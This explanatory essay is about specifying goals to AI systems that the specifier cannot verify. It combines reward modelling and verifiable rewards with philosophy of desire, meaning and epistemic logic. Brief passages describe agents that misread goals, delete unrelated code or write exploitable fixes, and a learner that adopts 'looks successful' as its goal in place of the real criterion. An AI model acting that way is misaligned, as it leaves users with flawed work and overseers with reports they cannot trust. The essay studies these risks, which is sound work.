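# Specifying goals to AI systems when the specifier cannot verify the result

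## What is a goal specification, and where does checking enter it?

A goal specification is whatever a person gives an AI system to convey the result they want. It may be a written instruction, an automated test, a set of worked examples or a large collection of ratings. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the difficulty of specification to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, and to principal–agent problems in economics, where one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. Midas soon discovered that he had worded his wish badly, but someone who asks an AI system for a proof too long to read, or for a medicine whose benefit shows decades later, may never discover a mistake in what they asked for.

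Suppose a company asks an AI system for a compound that lowers the rate of dementia thirty years after people take it. The company is the specifier, the person or group that sets the goal. The AI system is the learner, which has to acquire the goal through training or from an instruction. The criterion is the condition that a result must meet, which here is that thirty years on, people who took the compound have dementia less often than they would have without it. Fulfilment means that the compound meets this condition, whether or not anyone knows it. Recognition is the company's ability to tell, when it has the compound in hand, whether the compound fulfils the request. Verification is broader and includes any procedure by which a person or a machine establishes whether a result meets the criterion. On the day of delivery, the company cannot recognise whether the compound fulfils the request,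 although a thirty-year trial with a comparison group could verify it.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "output-focused" verification, which examines the result, from "process-focused" verification, which examines whatever produced it. The company could test the compound, or it could study how the system arrived at it and how the system's earlier compounds turned out. Carlsmith suggests that much of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, is coping with changes in how much people can rely on inspecting outputs.

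### Three ways to convey a goal

The simplest way to specify a goal is to state it in ordinary language. Users often do this with AI agents (systems that plan and act with tools such as a web browser), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Stating the goal requires no checking, but the need to check arises soon after. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent asked to fix a bug in a shared code repository. The agent may miss an unstated requirement, such as that the new version must still work with older software. It may repair the code but leave the tests out of date, remove an unrelated function, or write a fix so convoluted that reviewing it takes hours. It may also write a fix that attackers can exploit. Bansal and colleagues argue that because an agent may misunderstand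 or ignore a stated goal, the user also needs a way to verify how the agent understood the goal and what it did. A user who runs the program will notice the missing function, but can overlook the exploitable fix because the program still works.

Instructions also depend on checks that other people made earlier. After its first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text, a language model does not reliably follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model of the same size with further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops. That further training conveys a general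 goal, roughly "answer the question", using the other two ways of conveying a goal.

One way to specify a goal is to write a criterion that a program can score outputs against. Developers give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a coding problem with tests, and a program rewards the outputs that pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to judge the individual outputs, because whoever wrote the test did the judging in advance. That person had to know what counts as success and reduce it to something a program can compute from the output. The dementia company can write a program that scores how strongly a compound binds to some protein, but not one that counts cases of dementia in the 2050s. If it trains on binding strength, it has replaced its criterion with a proxy, a measurable stand-in.

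The remaining way to specify a goal is to supply examples and ratings. People write or select good answers as examples, and the model learns to produce text like them, so whoever picks the examples must already be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Ratings require the same judgment, but only after the model has produced something, and many thousands of times.

In the recipe for training on ratings that Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, a model writes several answers to the same question, and a person marks which one is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single number, higher for the sort of answer that people preferred. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. This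 repeats until the scores stop rising. People judge only a sample of the answers, and the reward model estimates their preferences for the rest.

The usual formula linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is short:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people choose each one half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the choices people made. The formula doesn't include whether A is correct. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model trained as intended gives the wrong answer the higher score.

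Learning from human ratings exists because many goals are hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward at each step, such as points in a game, and the learner maximises the total. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues instead relied on a human overseer who compared short stretches of behaviour. When the preferences were based on a known reward function, they could measure success by the total reward the learner collected. Otherwise, they could only look at the behaviour and judge how well it suited the overseer. Ratings spare the specifier from stating the criterion, but they depend entirely on the rater recognising good behaviour, whereas a program that scores a written criterion needs the criterion stated but does not depend on that recognition.

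### Stating a criterion and recognising success

A specifier may have either ability without the other, which gives four cases.

| | Can recognise success | Cannot recognise success |
|---|---|---|
| **Can state the criterion** | Checkmate | A program free of security holes |
| **Cannot state the criterion** | A picture of a bus | A good long-term future |

Checkmate has a short definition: the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. A player or a program can immediately apply this definition to any position. Either a written criterion or ratings would convey the goal.

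The bus example comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. People can see at a glance whether a photograph shows a bus, but would struggle to say precisely what makes the answer right. CSET appears to disagree, since it gives choosing the image tiles that contain a traffic light as an example of a task that is relatively easy to describe precisely. The disagreement is mostly about who reads the description. "Pick the tiles with a traffic light" is a complete instruction for someone who already knows what a traffic light is. It doesn't help a machine that lacks the concept and needs a rule about the brightness of pixels, and nobody has a short rule of that kind. Stating a criterion in the table's sense means giving conditions that don't rely on the reader's ability to recognise the thing,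 and by that standard Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger case.

The secure program has the opposite problem. Its owner can state the goal, which is that no input should let an outsider do anything the owner has not permitted. But the owner cannot confirm this by looking at the program, and tests find only the vulnerabilities they happen to probe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. An owner who fixed everything such an agent reported could still have a vulnerable program, and could not tell this from the agent's report. The dementia compound has the same problem. The company can state its criterion in one sentence, apart from some detail about diagnosis and dosage, but cannot tell a compound that meets it from one that does not.

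We lack both abilities when the goal is a good long-term future. People disagree about what would make a future good, every attempted definition has exceptions, and nobody alive today will be there to check the result.

How easily a result can be checked depends on who is checking and when. A beginner at chess can miss a checkmate, and in thirty years the company may know exactly what its compound did.

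### Why a specifier cannot tell

Sometimes the result comes too late. The company could wait, but training on ratings needs thousands of judgements, and a learner whose first rating arrives after thirty years learns nothing until then. Direct feedback can also be dangerous. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a drug to patients and watching what happens is very informative, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish harms no one, but the result may not track what the researcher cares about.

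A result can also be hidden from the specifier. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete every copy of a leaked document. Whether a copy survives is already settled, and the evidence may be on some server, but the user can see only the folders they have access to. To verify the result, they would need more access rather than more time.

Size is a different obstacle, because the specifier can see everything and could check any part of it, but not all of it. The owner of a million-line program may be able to follow every line, but there are too many to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI agents produce research quickly, since reviewers under pressure to get through more material catch fewer mistakes.

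Or the specifier may lack expertise. A patient cannot judge a diagnosis that a second doctor could judge in minutes. As long as some expert can judge the result, the specifier can rely on that person's judgment. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. He expects that to end on many tasks as models become more capable. The specifier would then have no expert to consult on those tasks.

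Finally, the concept itself may be unclear. Griffin's example is a request to write a good company culture document. More time, access and expertise would not settle whether the document is good until someone decides what "good" means. He points out that a company might judge it by a later effect such as profit, but this gives a definite answer only to people who wanted the document in order to raise profit.

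These obstacles combine in the case of the compound. Its effect comes late, what it does in the brain before then is largely hidden, and the company's managers would need specialists to interpret any early signs.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* instead uses "fuzzy" to mean hard to evaluate, and warns that benchmarks contain too few such tasks and so may overestimate what AI systems can do on long pieces of work. As Bowkis and colleagues use the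 word, a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. The bus is one example and, they think, much ordinary writing is another, which is why human ratings have worked well for training models to write.

A hard-to-supervise task is one on which human judgement of the result is systematically wrong. Scattered errors are fairly harmless because a majority vote can correct them. If 101 raters each err three times in ten, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong less than once in ten thousand times. But if they all err on the same cases for the same reason, the majority is wrong as often as a single rater, and adding raters does not help. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. Most experts polled in 1880 would have wrongly agreed that it existed. They changed their minds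 only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Researchers have so far made little progress on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Leike reports that his group spent a good part of 2025 on such tasks without much success. The group is unsure why, but its best guess is that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had recorded answers.

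The dementia compound does not fit neatly on the spectrum. Its criterion seems crisp, because experts with thirty years of data would mostly agree on whether it was met, but nobody can verify success when the learner needs the answer. Whether the task is also hard to supervise depends on how the raters err. If they are only guessing, their errors scatter and their ratings carry little information. If they have memory scores from a six-month trial, they will tend to favour compounds that raise those scores, and they will all err in the same direction wherever the early gain has no bearing on dementia at year thirty.

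## Can you ask for something you could not recognise?

The dementia company cannot tell, on the day of delivery, whether the compound it has received works. An old argument holds that the company has not even asked for a compound that works. To ask for something, you have to know what it is, and to know what it is, you have to be able to tell it apart from other things. So if you could not tell a good result from a bad one, you have not asked for the good one. Few people would dispute the first step, but philosophers have long argued over the second, usually while discussing searches, desires or the meanings of words rather than requests.

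### Meno's question

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from about 385 BC, a visitor to Athens named Meno tries several times to say what virtue is, and Socrates finds fault with each attempt. Socrates says he doesn't know what virtue is either and proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is. Even if he came across it, how would he know it was what he had been looking for? Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what they already know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

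The dilemma depends on the words "at all". According to a translator's note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno*, Meno's question is whether knowing is all or nothing. If people can partly know a thing, what they know can guide a search for the rest.

As evidence that the soul remembers things it learned before birth, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen square feet, and he needs eight. He tries three feet and gets nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight. The boy did not know the answer when he started, but he knew that the area had to be eight, and this was enough to reject two wrong answers and accept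 the right one.

The company also has partial knowledge. It knows roughly what dementia is, and that the compound must be safe to swallow and must act on the brain. This rules out most compounds, which is enough to guide a search. But the boy could check any square Socrates drew by working out its area, whereas the company has no comparable test for a compound. The boy's success shows that you can look for something you cannot yet identify, but it doesn't settle whether you can ask for something you will be unable to identify even once you have it.

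### Wanting whatever ends the wanting

Bertrand Russell's theory of desire in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) would support the recognition argument. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it has often found food, eats, and then perhaps sleeps. Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. He thought the same definitions would fit human beings. Discomfort makes us act, and our belief about what we want is a guess about what will stop the discomfort. The guess may be wrong because "only experience can show what causes a discomfort to cease".

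Russell's example is a man whose beloved has rejected him. He wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit how much she hurt him and thinks himself too civilised to want something so crude. He feels restless and decides he wants to travel round the world. The trip disappoints him until he hears that someone has rejected her in turn. Then he suddenly enjoys the tropical islands much more.

This is partly right. A client who turns down four designs and accepts the fifth may well say the fifth was what she wanted all along. Extended to requests, the theory implies that what you asked for is whatever would make you stop asking. But a convincing report would make the dementia company stop asking, even if the compound did nothing.

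Ludwig Wittgenstein saw this difficulty in his *Philosophical Remarks*, written around 1930. He took Russell's theory to mean that if he gave someone an order and was happy with what they then did, they had carried out the order. He objected that if he wanted to eat an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, then by Russell's reasoning the punch was what he originally wanted.

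The philosopher Peter Baumann, in *Ludwig’s Punch and Bertie’s Comeback* (2020), separates three things that can happen to a desire. It can simply cease, as it does after the punch. It can be satisfied, when the person's own efforts bring relief or pleasure. Or it can be fulfilled, when what the person wanted comes about. Russell's definition makes an exception for cycles that an accident interrupts, but Baumann doubts that this excludes the punch, because we can only call something an interruption if we already know what the cycle was. He thinks it is better to require that the ending be pleasant and result from the person's own behaviour, which does exclude the punch.

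It does not account for another of Wittgenstein's examples, which Baumann quotes from the *Blue Book*. People sometimes say that they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. On Russell's theory this makes no sense, because if the pear brought relief, they had wished for the pear. People can also get what they wanted and not be satisfied. In an example of Baumann's, Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is still hungry. Baumann concludes that Wittgenstein was right about the main point: what a desire is for is part of the desire itself, and no later discovery about what relieved it can change that.

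Russell noticed that people can satisfy themselves with beliefs. He wrote that we would like everyone to admire us, and that we can get much of the satisfaction just by believing that everyone does. He thought such satisfaction was always incomplete because some of the original discomfort remained. That is plausible for the rejected lover, whose anger persists whatever he believes about it. But a manager who has read a false report of success may have no discomfort left, and if the compound fails in thirty years, he may have retired or died by then.

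Baumann still keeps part of Russell's view. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" is a strange thing to say, and he argues that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that having it would be satisfying, or at least worth choosing, in some way. This links two beliefs she holds in advance, so it doesn't require her to be there when the thing happens, or to notice it. A manager can believe that having fewer cases of dementia in the 2050s would be well worthwhile without expecting to see any of the patients.

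### What fixes the content of a request

Wittgenstein's later view, in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), was that what someone asked for is determined by the words of the order, which already describe what would carry it out, and not by whether the result brings relief. Carrying out the order "Bring me sugar" means doing what we call bringing sugar, whatever effects the order has. Someone who hears the nonsensical "Milk me sugar" may stare and gape, but Wittgenstein would not call it an order to stare and gape, even if the speaker wanted exactly that effect.

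The philosopher Tim Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, thinks this is too simple. Suppose you expect the postman to bring your mail, and you don't know that the local parson has taken a second job as a postman. You are surprised to find the parson in your yard with a mailbag, yet his delivery fulfils your expectation. Crane's explanation is that an expectation represents a type of event, and any event of that type fulfils it, whether or not you would describe the event that way. If so, you could see what you were waiting for and not recognise it. You might take the parson for an ordinary visitor and keep waiting for mail that had already arrived. The company could be in the same position with a molecule that it knows only by its structural formula.

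John Searle worked out the corresponding account for requests. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he listed the conditions under which a person makes one:

- What the speaker asks for is a future act of the hearer.
- The hearer can do it, and the speaker believes so.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway.
- The speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

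In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle used the term "conditions of satisfaction" for whatever must be the case for a desire, belief, order or promise to succeed. Satisfaction in this sense corresponds to what Baumann calls fulfilment and involves no feeling. An order succeeds when the hearer carries it out, and Searle never requires that the speaker be able to tell afterwards whether the hearer did so.

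An opponent could answer that Searle left a condition out, but adding it would rule out requests that people make all the time. For example, a woman asks in her will that her piano go to her niece. She will be dead when the request is carried out and will recognise nothing, but her executor knows what she asked for and a court can enforce it.

The same holds for desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe to be fatal. He wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit used this case against the theory that a person's life goes better whenever one of their desires is fulfilled, because he found it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better. The case only counts against the theory if the recovery did fulfil his desire, which Parfit took for granted.

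| Case | Does the wanting stop? | Does the person feel satisfied? | Does the person get what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punch removes the appetite for an apple | Yes | No | No |
| A pear replaces the apple | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parfit's stranger recovers after he has forgotten the meeting | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company believes a false report about its compound | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matches neither of the other two, so it is hard to see how relief or satisfaction could determine what a person wanted.

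### Asking for an elm

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam considered how words get their meaning when the speaker cannot identify the things they name. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of each was much the same, a large deciduous tree. He could still use "elm" to mean elms and "beech" to mean beeches, because other English speakers can tell the two apart and he used the words as they do. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, the person who wears a gold ring and the person who sells it both mean gold when they say "gold", even if only someone else knows how to test whether the metal is really gold.

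Putnam could order an elm from a nursery even though he could not tell an elm from a beech. If the nursery sent a beech, he might not notice for years, but it would still be the wrong tree. A neighbour who knew about trees could tell him so, and he would then have grounds for complaint. This is a counterexample to the claim that you know what you are asking for only if you could pick it out yourself.

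The defender of that claim can retreat to a weaker one, that somebody must be able to pick it out. Putnam also imagined a metal in ancient Greece that passed every test Archimedes had for gold but had a different underlying structure. Archimedes would have called it gold, but Putnam says this would have been a mistake, because Archimedes used "gold" to mean whatever had the same nature as the ordinary samples around him. A Greek king who ordered a gold crown and received one made of the other metal would have received the wrong crown, although nobody then alive could have shown it.

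The crown was probably the wrong one even before somebody invented a better test, though the Greek word for gold may not have been so precise before anyone had the chemistry to support it. The example also relies on people having plenty of real gold to point to.

### Dummett's challenge

In each of these cases, someone could at some point tell whether the request had been met. The executor can see where the piano went, the stranger's doctor can confirm the recovery, a botanist can identify the elm, and a later chemist can test the crown. The English philosopher Michael Dummett thought it much more troubling if nobody could ever recognise success than if only the requester could not.

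Dummett's 1959 paper "Truth" discusses the sentence "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who never faced danger. Perhaps there is no evidence either way and never will be. The paper also discusses "A city will never be built on this spot". An oracle that could tell you whether there will be a city here in any particular year would not settle the matter, because you would never run out of years to ask about. If you turned the second sentence into a request that nobody ever build a city here, no one could ever report that the request had been fulfilled.

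In the 1970s, Dummett set out two arguments against realists, by which he meant philosophers who hold that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true, even if nobody could ever find out whether it is.

The acquisition argument concerns how we learn language. A child learns "it's raining" from people who use the sentence when it rains and correct her when she gets it wrong. This works because she and her teachers can both see the weather. If a sentence could be true without anyone being able to tell, her teachers could not teach it by pointing to a case where it is true, or use such a case to correct her. It is then unclear how she could have learned what it would be for the sentence to be true.

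The manifestation argument concerns how we show that we understand a sentence. If understanding were hidden in the speaker's mind and made no difference to what the speaker did, nobody could know that anyone else understood anything. A child shows that she understands "it's raining" by agreeing with it when it rains and disagreeing when it doesn't. But if a sentence could be true without anyone being able to detect it, nobody can show in this way that they understand it. A speaker might explain the sentence in other words, but then she would have to show that she understood those words.

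In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether we understand the question of whether the sequence 7777 occurs in the digits of pi. He answers that we understand it only as far as our explanations go, for instance when we show someone what it means for 415 to occur. He also gives a sentence that looks sensible but isn't: "I have n friends and n² + 2n + 2 = 0". No real number solves that equation, so a host who asked an assistant to invite n friends, with n defined this way, would be asking for something impossible, and might not notice until they tried to solve for n. A person can therefore wrongly think they have made a request that someone could carry out.

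One realist reply is that we understand new sentences by combining words we learned elsewhere. We learn "city", "build" and "here" from cases anyone can check, and we learn "never" from sentences such as "he never came to the party". Dummett's side can answer that this assumes the point in dispute. We can check who came to a party by staying until it ends, but we can't do the same for all of future time, so the lesson about parties may not have taught us what "never" means when the period has no end.

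In a 1978 paper on Dummett's view of the past, John McDowell gave a different reply. When we learn to recognise some instances of a kind of fact, we acquire an idea of that kind of fact which includes instances we are in no position to recognise. A child who learns about rain by watching it also understands that it rains at sea when nobody is there. McDowell's point seems right about rain and about most of the past. It is less clear how it would apply to Jones if we think bravery is nothing more than how a person responds to danger.

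Other realists say that Dummett had too narrow a view of how people show what they understand. Someone who understands the request about the city knows that it would fail if a city ever stood on the spot. They also know that buying the land and putting a covenant on it would help, but planting a hedge would not. They can demonstrate this knowledge today. Dummett himself considered explaining a statement's meaning by what would show it to be false. Such a theory has less difficulty with the city, because failure would be easy to see, even though nobody could ever certify success.

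In *Realism and Truth* (1984), Michael Devitt defended the more radical reply of rejecting Dummett's demand. On this view, people understand words because they stand in the right causal connections to the things the words are about. They need not be able to display knowledge of what would make each sentence true. Putnam's use of "elm" fits this view well. But the view is an alternative theory of understanding, and someone who shares Dummett's starting point won't accept it just because it avoids his conclusion.

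These replies limit the range of requests that Dummett's challenge threatens. The challenge has most force when no possible observation, by anyone at any time, would count for or against success, and very few practical requests are like that. The replies do not refute Dummett, who presented his arguments as a challenge to explain something and not as proof that nobody could.

### The dementia compound

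The company's request is not one of them, because a thirty-year trial could settle whether the compound works. Doctors can diagnose dementia, and everyone knows how to count cases and years. The managers can rely on doctors to settle what "dementia" refers to, as Putnam relied on botanists for "elm".

One part of the criterion does resemble Dummett's example of Jones. The compound is supposed to lower the rate of dementia below what it would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people without it. If one woman takes the compound and stays well, it may never be possible to know whether the compound was the reason. But if a large group of people are randomly assigned to the compound or a placebo, the placebo group is a good guide to what would have happened without the compound. That is enough for the company's request, because it asked only for a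 lower rate, not to know which patients the compound had protected.

The content of the request does not depend on anyone running the trial. If the company went bankrupt in year ten and its records burned, the compound would still either lower the rate or not, and the company would still have asked for one that did.

If the company cannot recognise what it asked for, though, it cannot enforce its request when it matters. It can reject a compound that makes mice ill or never reaches the brain, but not one that will fail in year thirty, because it does not know which compounds those are. It could write a contract that delays payment until the trial ends, but it would then depend on future researchers to recognise the result and on the supplier still being in business.

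Correction runs into the same limit, and Dummett's acquisition argument is of practical use here even to people who reject his conclusion about meaning. Suppose the company tries to teach a learner its goal only by approving some compounds and rejecting others. Its verdict on a compound x can depend only on o(x), which is everything the company can observe about x before it has to decide. Now suppose x would lower the rate of dementia and another compound, y, would not. If o(x) = o(y), the company has no basis for approving one and rejecting the other.

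So no number of corrections from the company can separate "lowers the rate of dementia after thirty years" from "looks to the company, within six months, as though it will". The two descriptions differ only for compounds whose appearance is misleading, and the company cannot identify those. A learner with no other information, as in the simplest form of training on ratings, has no more reason to adopt the first goal than the second.

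The company can do better by saying what it wants in words the learner already understands. Putnam could order an elm because the people at the nursery already knew what elms were. He could not have taught them what an elm was by approving some trees and rejecting others, because he could not tell elms from beeches and would have approved both.

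## How does knowing what you asked for differ from knowing that you got it?

A person who orders an elm but can't tell elms from beeches knows what they want in one sense but not in another. "Knowing what you want" can mean knowing what would count as success, knowing that something meets that criterion, knowing which thing meets it, or knowing that the thing delivered meets it.

Epistemic logic, the study of reasoning about knowledge, has a notation for three of these. Let φ(x) mean "candidate x meets the criterion". The symbol ∃x means "there is at least one x such that", K means "the specifier knows that", and d is the name or description of the thing delivered.

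| What the specifier knows | In symbols | If the request is for a factor of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| That something meets the criterion | K∃xφ(x) | 91 has a factor other than 1 and 91 |
| Which thing meets it | ∃xKφ(x) | 7 is such a factor |
| That the thing delivered meets it | Kφ(d) | The number in the reply is such a factor |

K∃xφ(x) means that the specifier knows something suitable exists, though perhaps not which thing it is. Moving ∃x in front of K gives ∃xKφ(x), which means that there is a particular thing the specifier knows to be suitable.

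The table leaves out knowing what would count as success because all three formulas presuppose that the specifier understands φ. The formula ∀x(Kφ(x) ∨ K¬φ(x)) is too strong to express this knowledge, because it means that for every candidate x, the specifier knows whether x meets the criterion. The dementia company understands its criterion but can tell whether a compound meets it in hardly any case.

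### The factors of 91

Suppose you want a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is a prime other than 2, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when you divide it by p. So if 91 is prime, 2^90 must leave remainder 1 when you divide it by 91.

Dividing 2^12 by 91 leaves remainder 1, because 2^12 = 4096 = 45 × 91 + 1. Raising 2^12 to the seventh power gives 2^84, which also leaves remainder 1. Multiplying by 2^6 gives 2^90, which leaves remainder 64. This shows that 91 is not prime, so it must have factors other than 1 and itself, but it doesn't show what they are.

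If someone gives you 7 and 13 as factors of 91, you can multiply them to check. You then know which numbers are factors and that what you received is right. You learn both at once because you can see from the numeral "7" which number it names, but you can have either piece of knowledge without the other. If a mathematician you trust hands you a sealed envelope and says it holds a factor of 91, you know that the number inside meets your criterion, but not which number it is. If you have already worked out that 7 is a factor and a stranger hands you a sealed envelope, you know a number that meets your criterion, but not whether the envelope contains one.

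### Answers that name something you don't know

Jaakko Hintikka (1989), in *Questioning as a Philosophical Method*, treated a question as a request for a certain state of knowledge. Someone who asks "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?" wants to be able to say truthfully "I know who killed Roger Ackroyd." Hintikka analysed that statement as ∃xK(x killed Roger Ackroyd), meaning that there is a particular person whom the asker knows to be the killer.

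On his account, you know whatever is true in every situation that your information has not ruled out. Suppose a detective has narrowed the suspects to the butler and the secretary. Somebody killed Ackroyd in either case, so the detective knows that somebody did it. But no single person is the killer in both cases, so he doesn't know who did it. He then learns from a reliable witness that the person who left by the terrace killed Ackroyd. That description may fit the butler in one case and the secretary in the other, so he still has to find out who left by the terrace.

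Hintikka concluded that a reply d answers the question conclusively if and only if the asker knows who d is, written ∃xK(d = x). He argued that the reply itself can supply this knowledge, but it has to name the right thing and give the asker enough information to know what the name refers to. This was his solution to Meno's puzzle, which he thought arises because the condition can seem to require that the asker already know the answer.

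Now suppose the dementia company asks which compound lowers the rate of dementia, and the AI system answers "compound X". If the company has never heard of compound X, the answer is not conclusive. A structural formula would tell the company's chemists which molecule the system meant, but not whether it works. Hintikka's criterion doesn't cover this problem because he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the reply was true, honest and backed by sufficient information. On that assumption, the company would know from the reply that compound X lowers the rate of dementia, and would only have to find out what compound X is. Without that assumption, the company also has to find out whether the compound works.

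A reply can also be certain to meet the criterion but still be useless. If you ask for a factor of 91 and someone replies "its smallest factor greater than 1", you know this number meets your criterion, but you could have given that reply yourself once you knew 91 was not prime.

How much you need to know about d depends on what you want to do with it. Yanjing Wang's survey of logics of knowledge, *Beyond knowing that* (2016), illustrates this with Hintikka's distinction between two ways of knowing who Bill is. At a party, you may know who he is because you can point to him, or you may know that he is the mayor and a well-known logician without being able to find him in the room. Similarly, a nurse may be able to point to the vial of compound X without knowing its formula, while a chemist who knows the formula may be unable to pick out the vial.

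A single thing can also have two names. Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, discusses Gottlob Frege's example of Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. Jane believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening but has never heard the name "Phosphorus". Most people would say she doesn't believe that Phosphorus is visible in the evening, but some philosophers reply that she does, because it is the same belief about the same planet. Similarly, compound X could be a molecule that the company tested years ago under another name and found to be poisonous to mice. Whichever side is right about belief, the company won't act on its old results until someone tells it that the two names refer to one molecule.

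Hintikka's account has difficulty with mathematical facts such as the factors of 91. The number 7 is a factor of 91 in every possible situation, including every one that your information leaves open, so by Hintikka's definition you knew this all along. His approach implies that people know every logical consequence of what they know, which he listed among its open problems. The formulas in the table still describe a real change in what you know when you hear "7", but Hintikka's interpretation of K doesn't explain such changes in mathematics.

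### A logic of "knowing what"

Logics that combine K and ∃ freely are often undecidable, which means no program can work out, for every formula, whether it is valid. Wang instead proposes treating "knows what" as a single symbol, Kv. Kv c means a person knows the value of c, such as a password or a price. Kv c is true when c has the same value in every situation the person has not ruled out.

The new symbol behaves differently from K. If you know that your colleague knows that the office is closed, then you also know that it is closed, because nobody can know something false. But you can know that your colleague knows what the password is without knowing the password yourself.

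The dementia company can know that its supplier knows which molecule is in the vial and still not know which one it is. But if the company knows that the supplier knows the molecule works, then the company also knows it works, even if it understands none of the evidence. So a company that trusts an expert can learn that its request has been fulfilled without learning what fulfilled it. This doesn't make verification easy, because the company has to know that the supplier really knows the molecule works, and a confident supplier may only believe it does.

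Wang and his colleagues also studied conditional knowledge of a value. In Wang's example, he has forgotten his password for a website, but he knows what it is if it has four digits, because he has only ever had one four-digit password. Similarly, if the company has ruled out all but one of its candidates, it knows which one works if any does, but it may still not know whether any does.

### Does knowing what reduce to knowing that?

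Philosophers disagree about whether knowing who, where or what is just knowing that something is the case. Brogaard describes two camps. Reductionists, including Hintikka and David Lewis, hold that John knows who stole his car if he knows some fact that answers the question. Anti-reductionists, led by Jonathan Schaffer, hold that he must know the fact as the true answer to that question. Brogaard rejects both views and argues that knowing who, where or what is a special kind of knowledge about a particular thing.

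Schaffer imagines a viewer who sees George Bush on television. The viewer can't tell Bush from Will Ferrell, who does a very good impression of him, but can see that the person is not Janet Jackson. So the viewer knows whether it is Bush or Jackson, but not whether it is Bush or Ferrell, although "It's Bush" is the right answer to both questions. One reductionist reply, in *knowledge wh and the problem of convergent knowledge*, is that such questions can have more than one true answer, so the two claims about what the viewer knows need not concern the same fact.

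Schaffer's example applies to any claim that a specifier can recognise success. After a month of tests, the company may be able to tell a vial of dementia drug from a vial of poison, but not from a vial of something that does nothing.

Another objection to reductionism, from George (2013) in *Knowing‐‘wh’, Mention‐Some Readings, and Non‐Reducibility*, concerns false beliefs. Yang (2023), in *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity*, gives a version of the standard example. Alice knows that Newstopia sells newspapers, but she also wrongly believes that Paperworld sells them. Many people say that she doesn't know where to buy a newspaper. Phillips and George (2016), in *Know Wh Handout*, conclude that knowing where depends on which false answers you believe as well as which true ones you know. Yang writes the stronger condition as ∃xKφ(x) ∧ ∀x(Bφ(x) → φ(x)), where B means "believes that".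 This requires that you know of something that meets the criterion and that everything you believe meets it really does.

Yang also describes a case in which knowing how to do something seems to require less than knowledge. Bob learns how to change a light bulb from a book in which all the other instructions are wrong, and the light bulb instructions are right only because of a printing error. His belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge, but it seems natural to say that he knows how to change a light bulb. Yang reports no consensus on either case.

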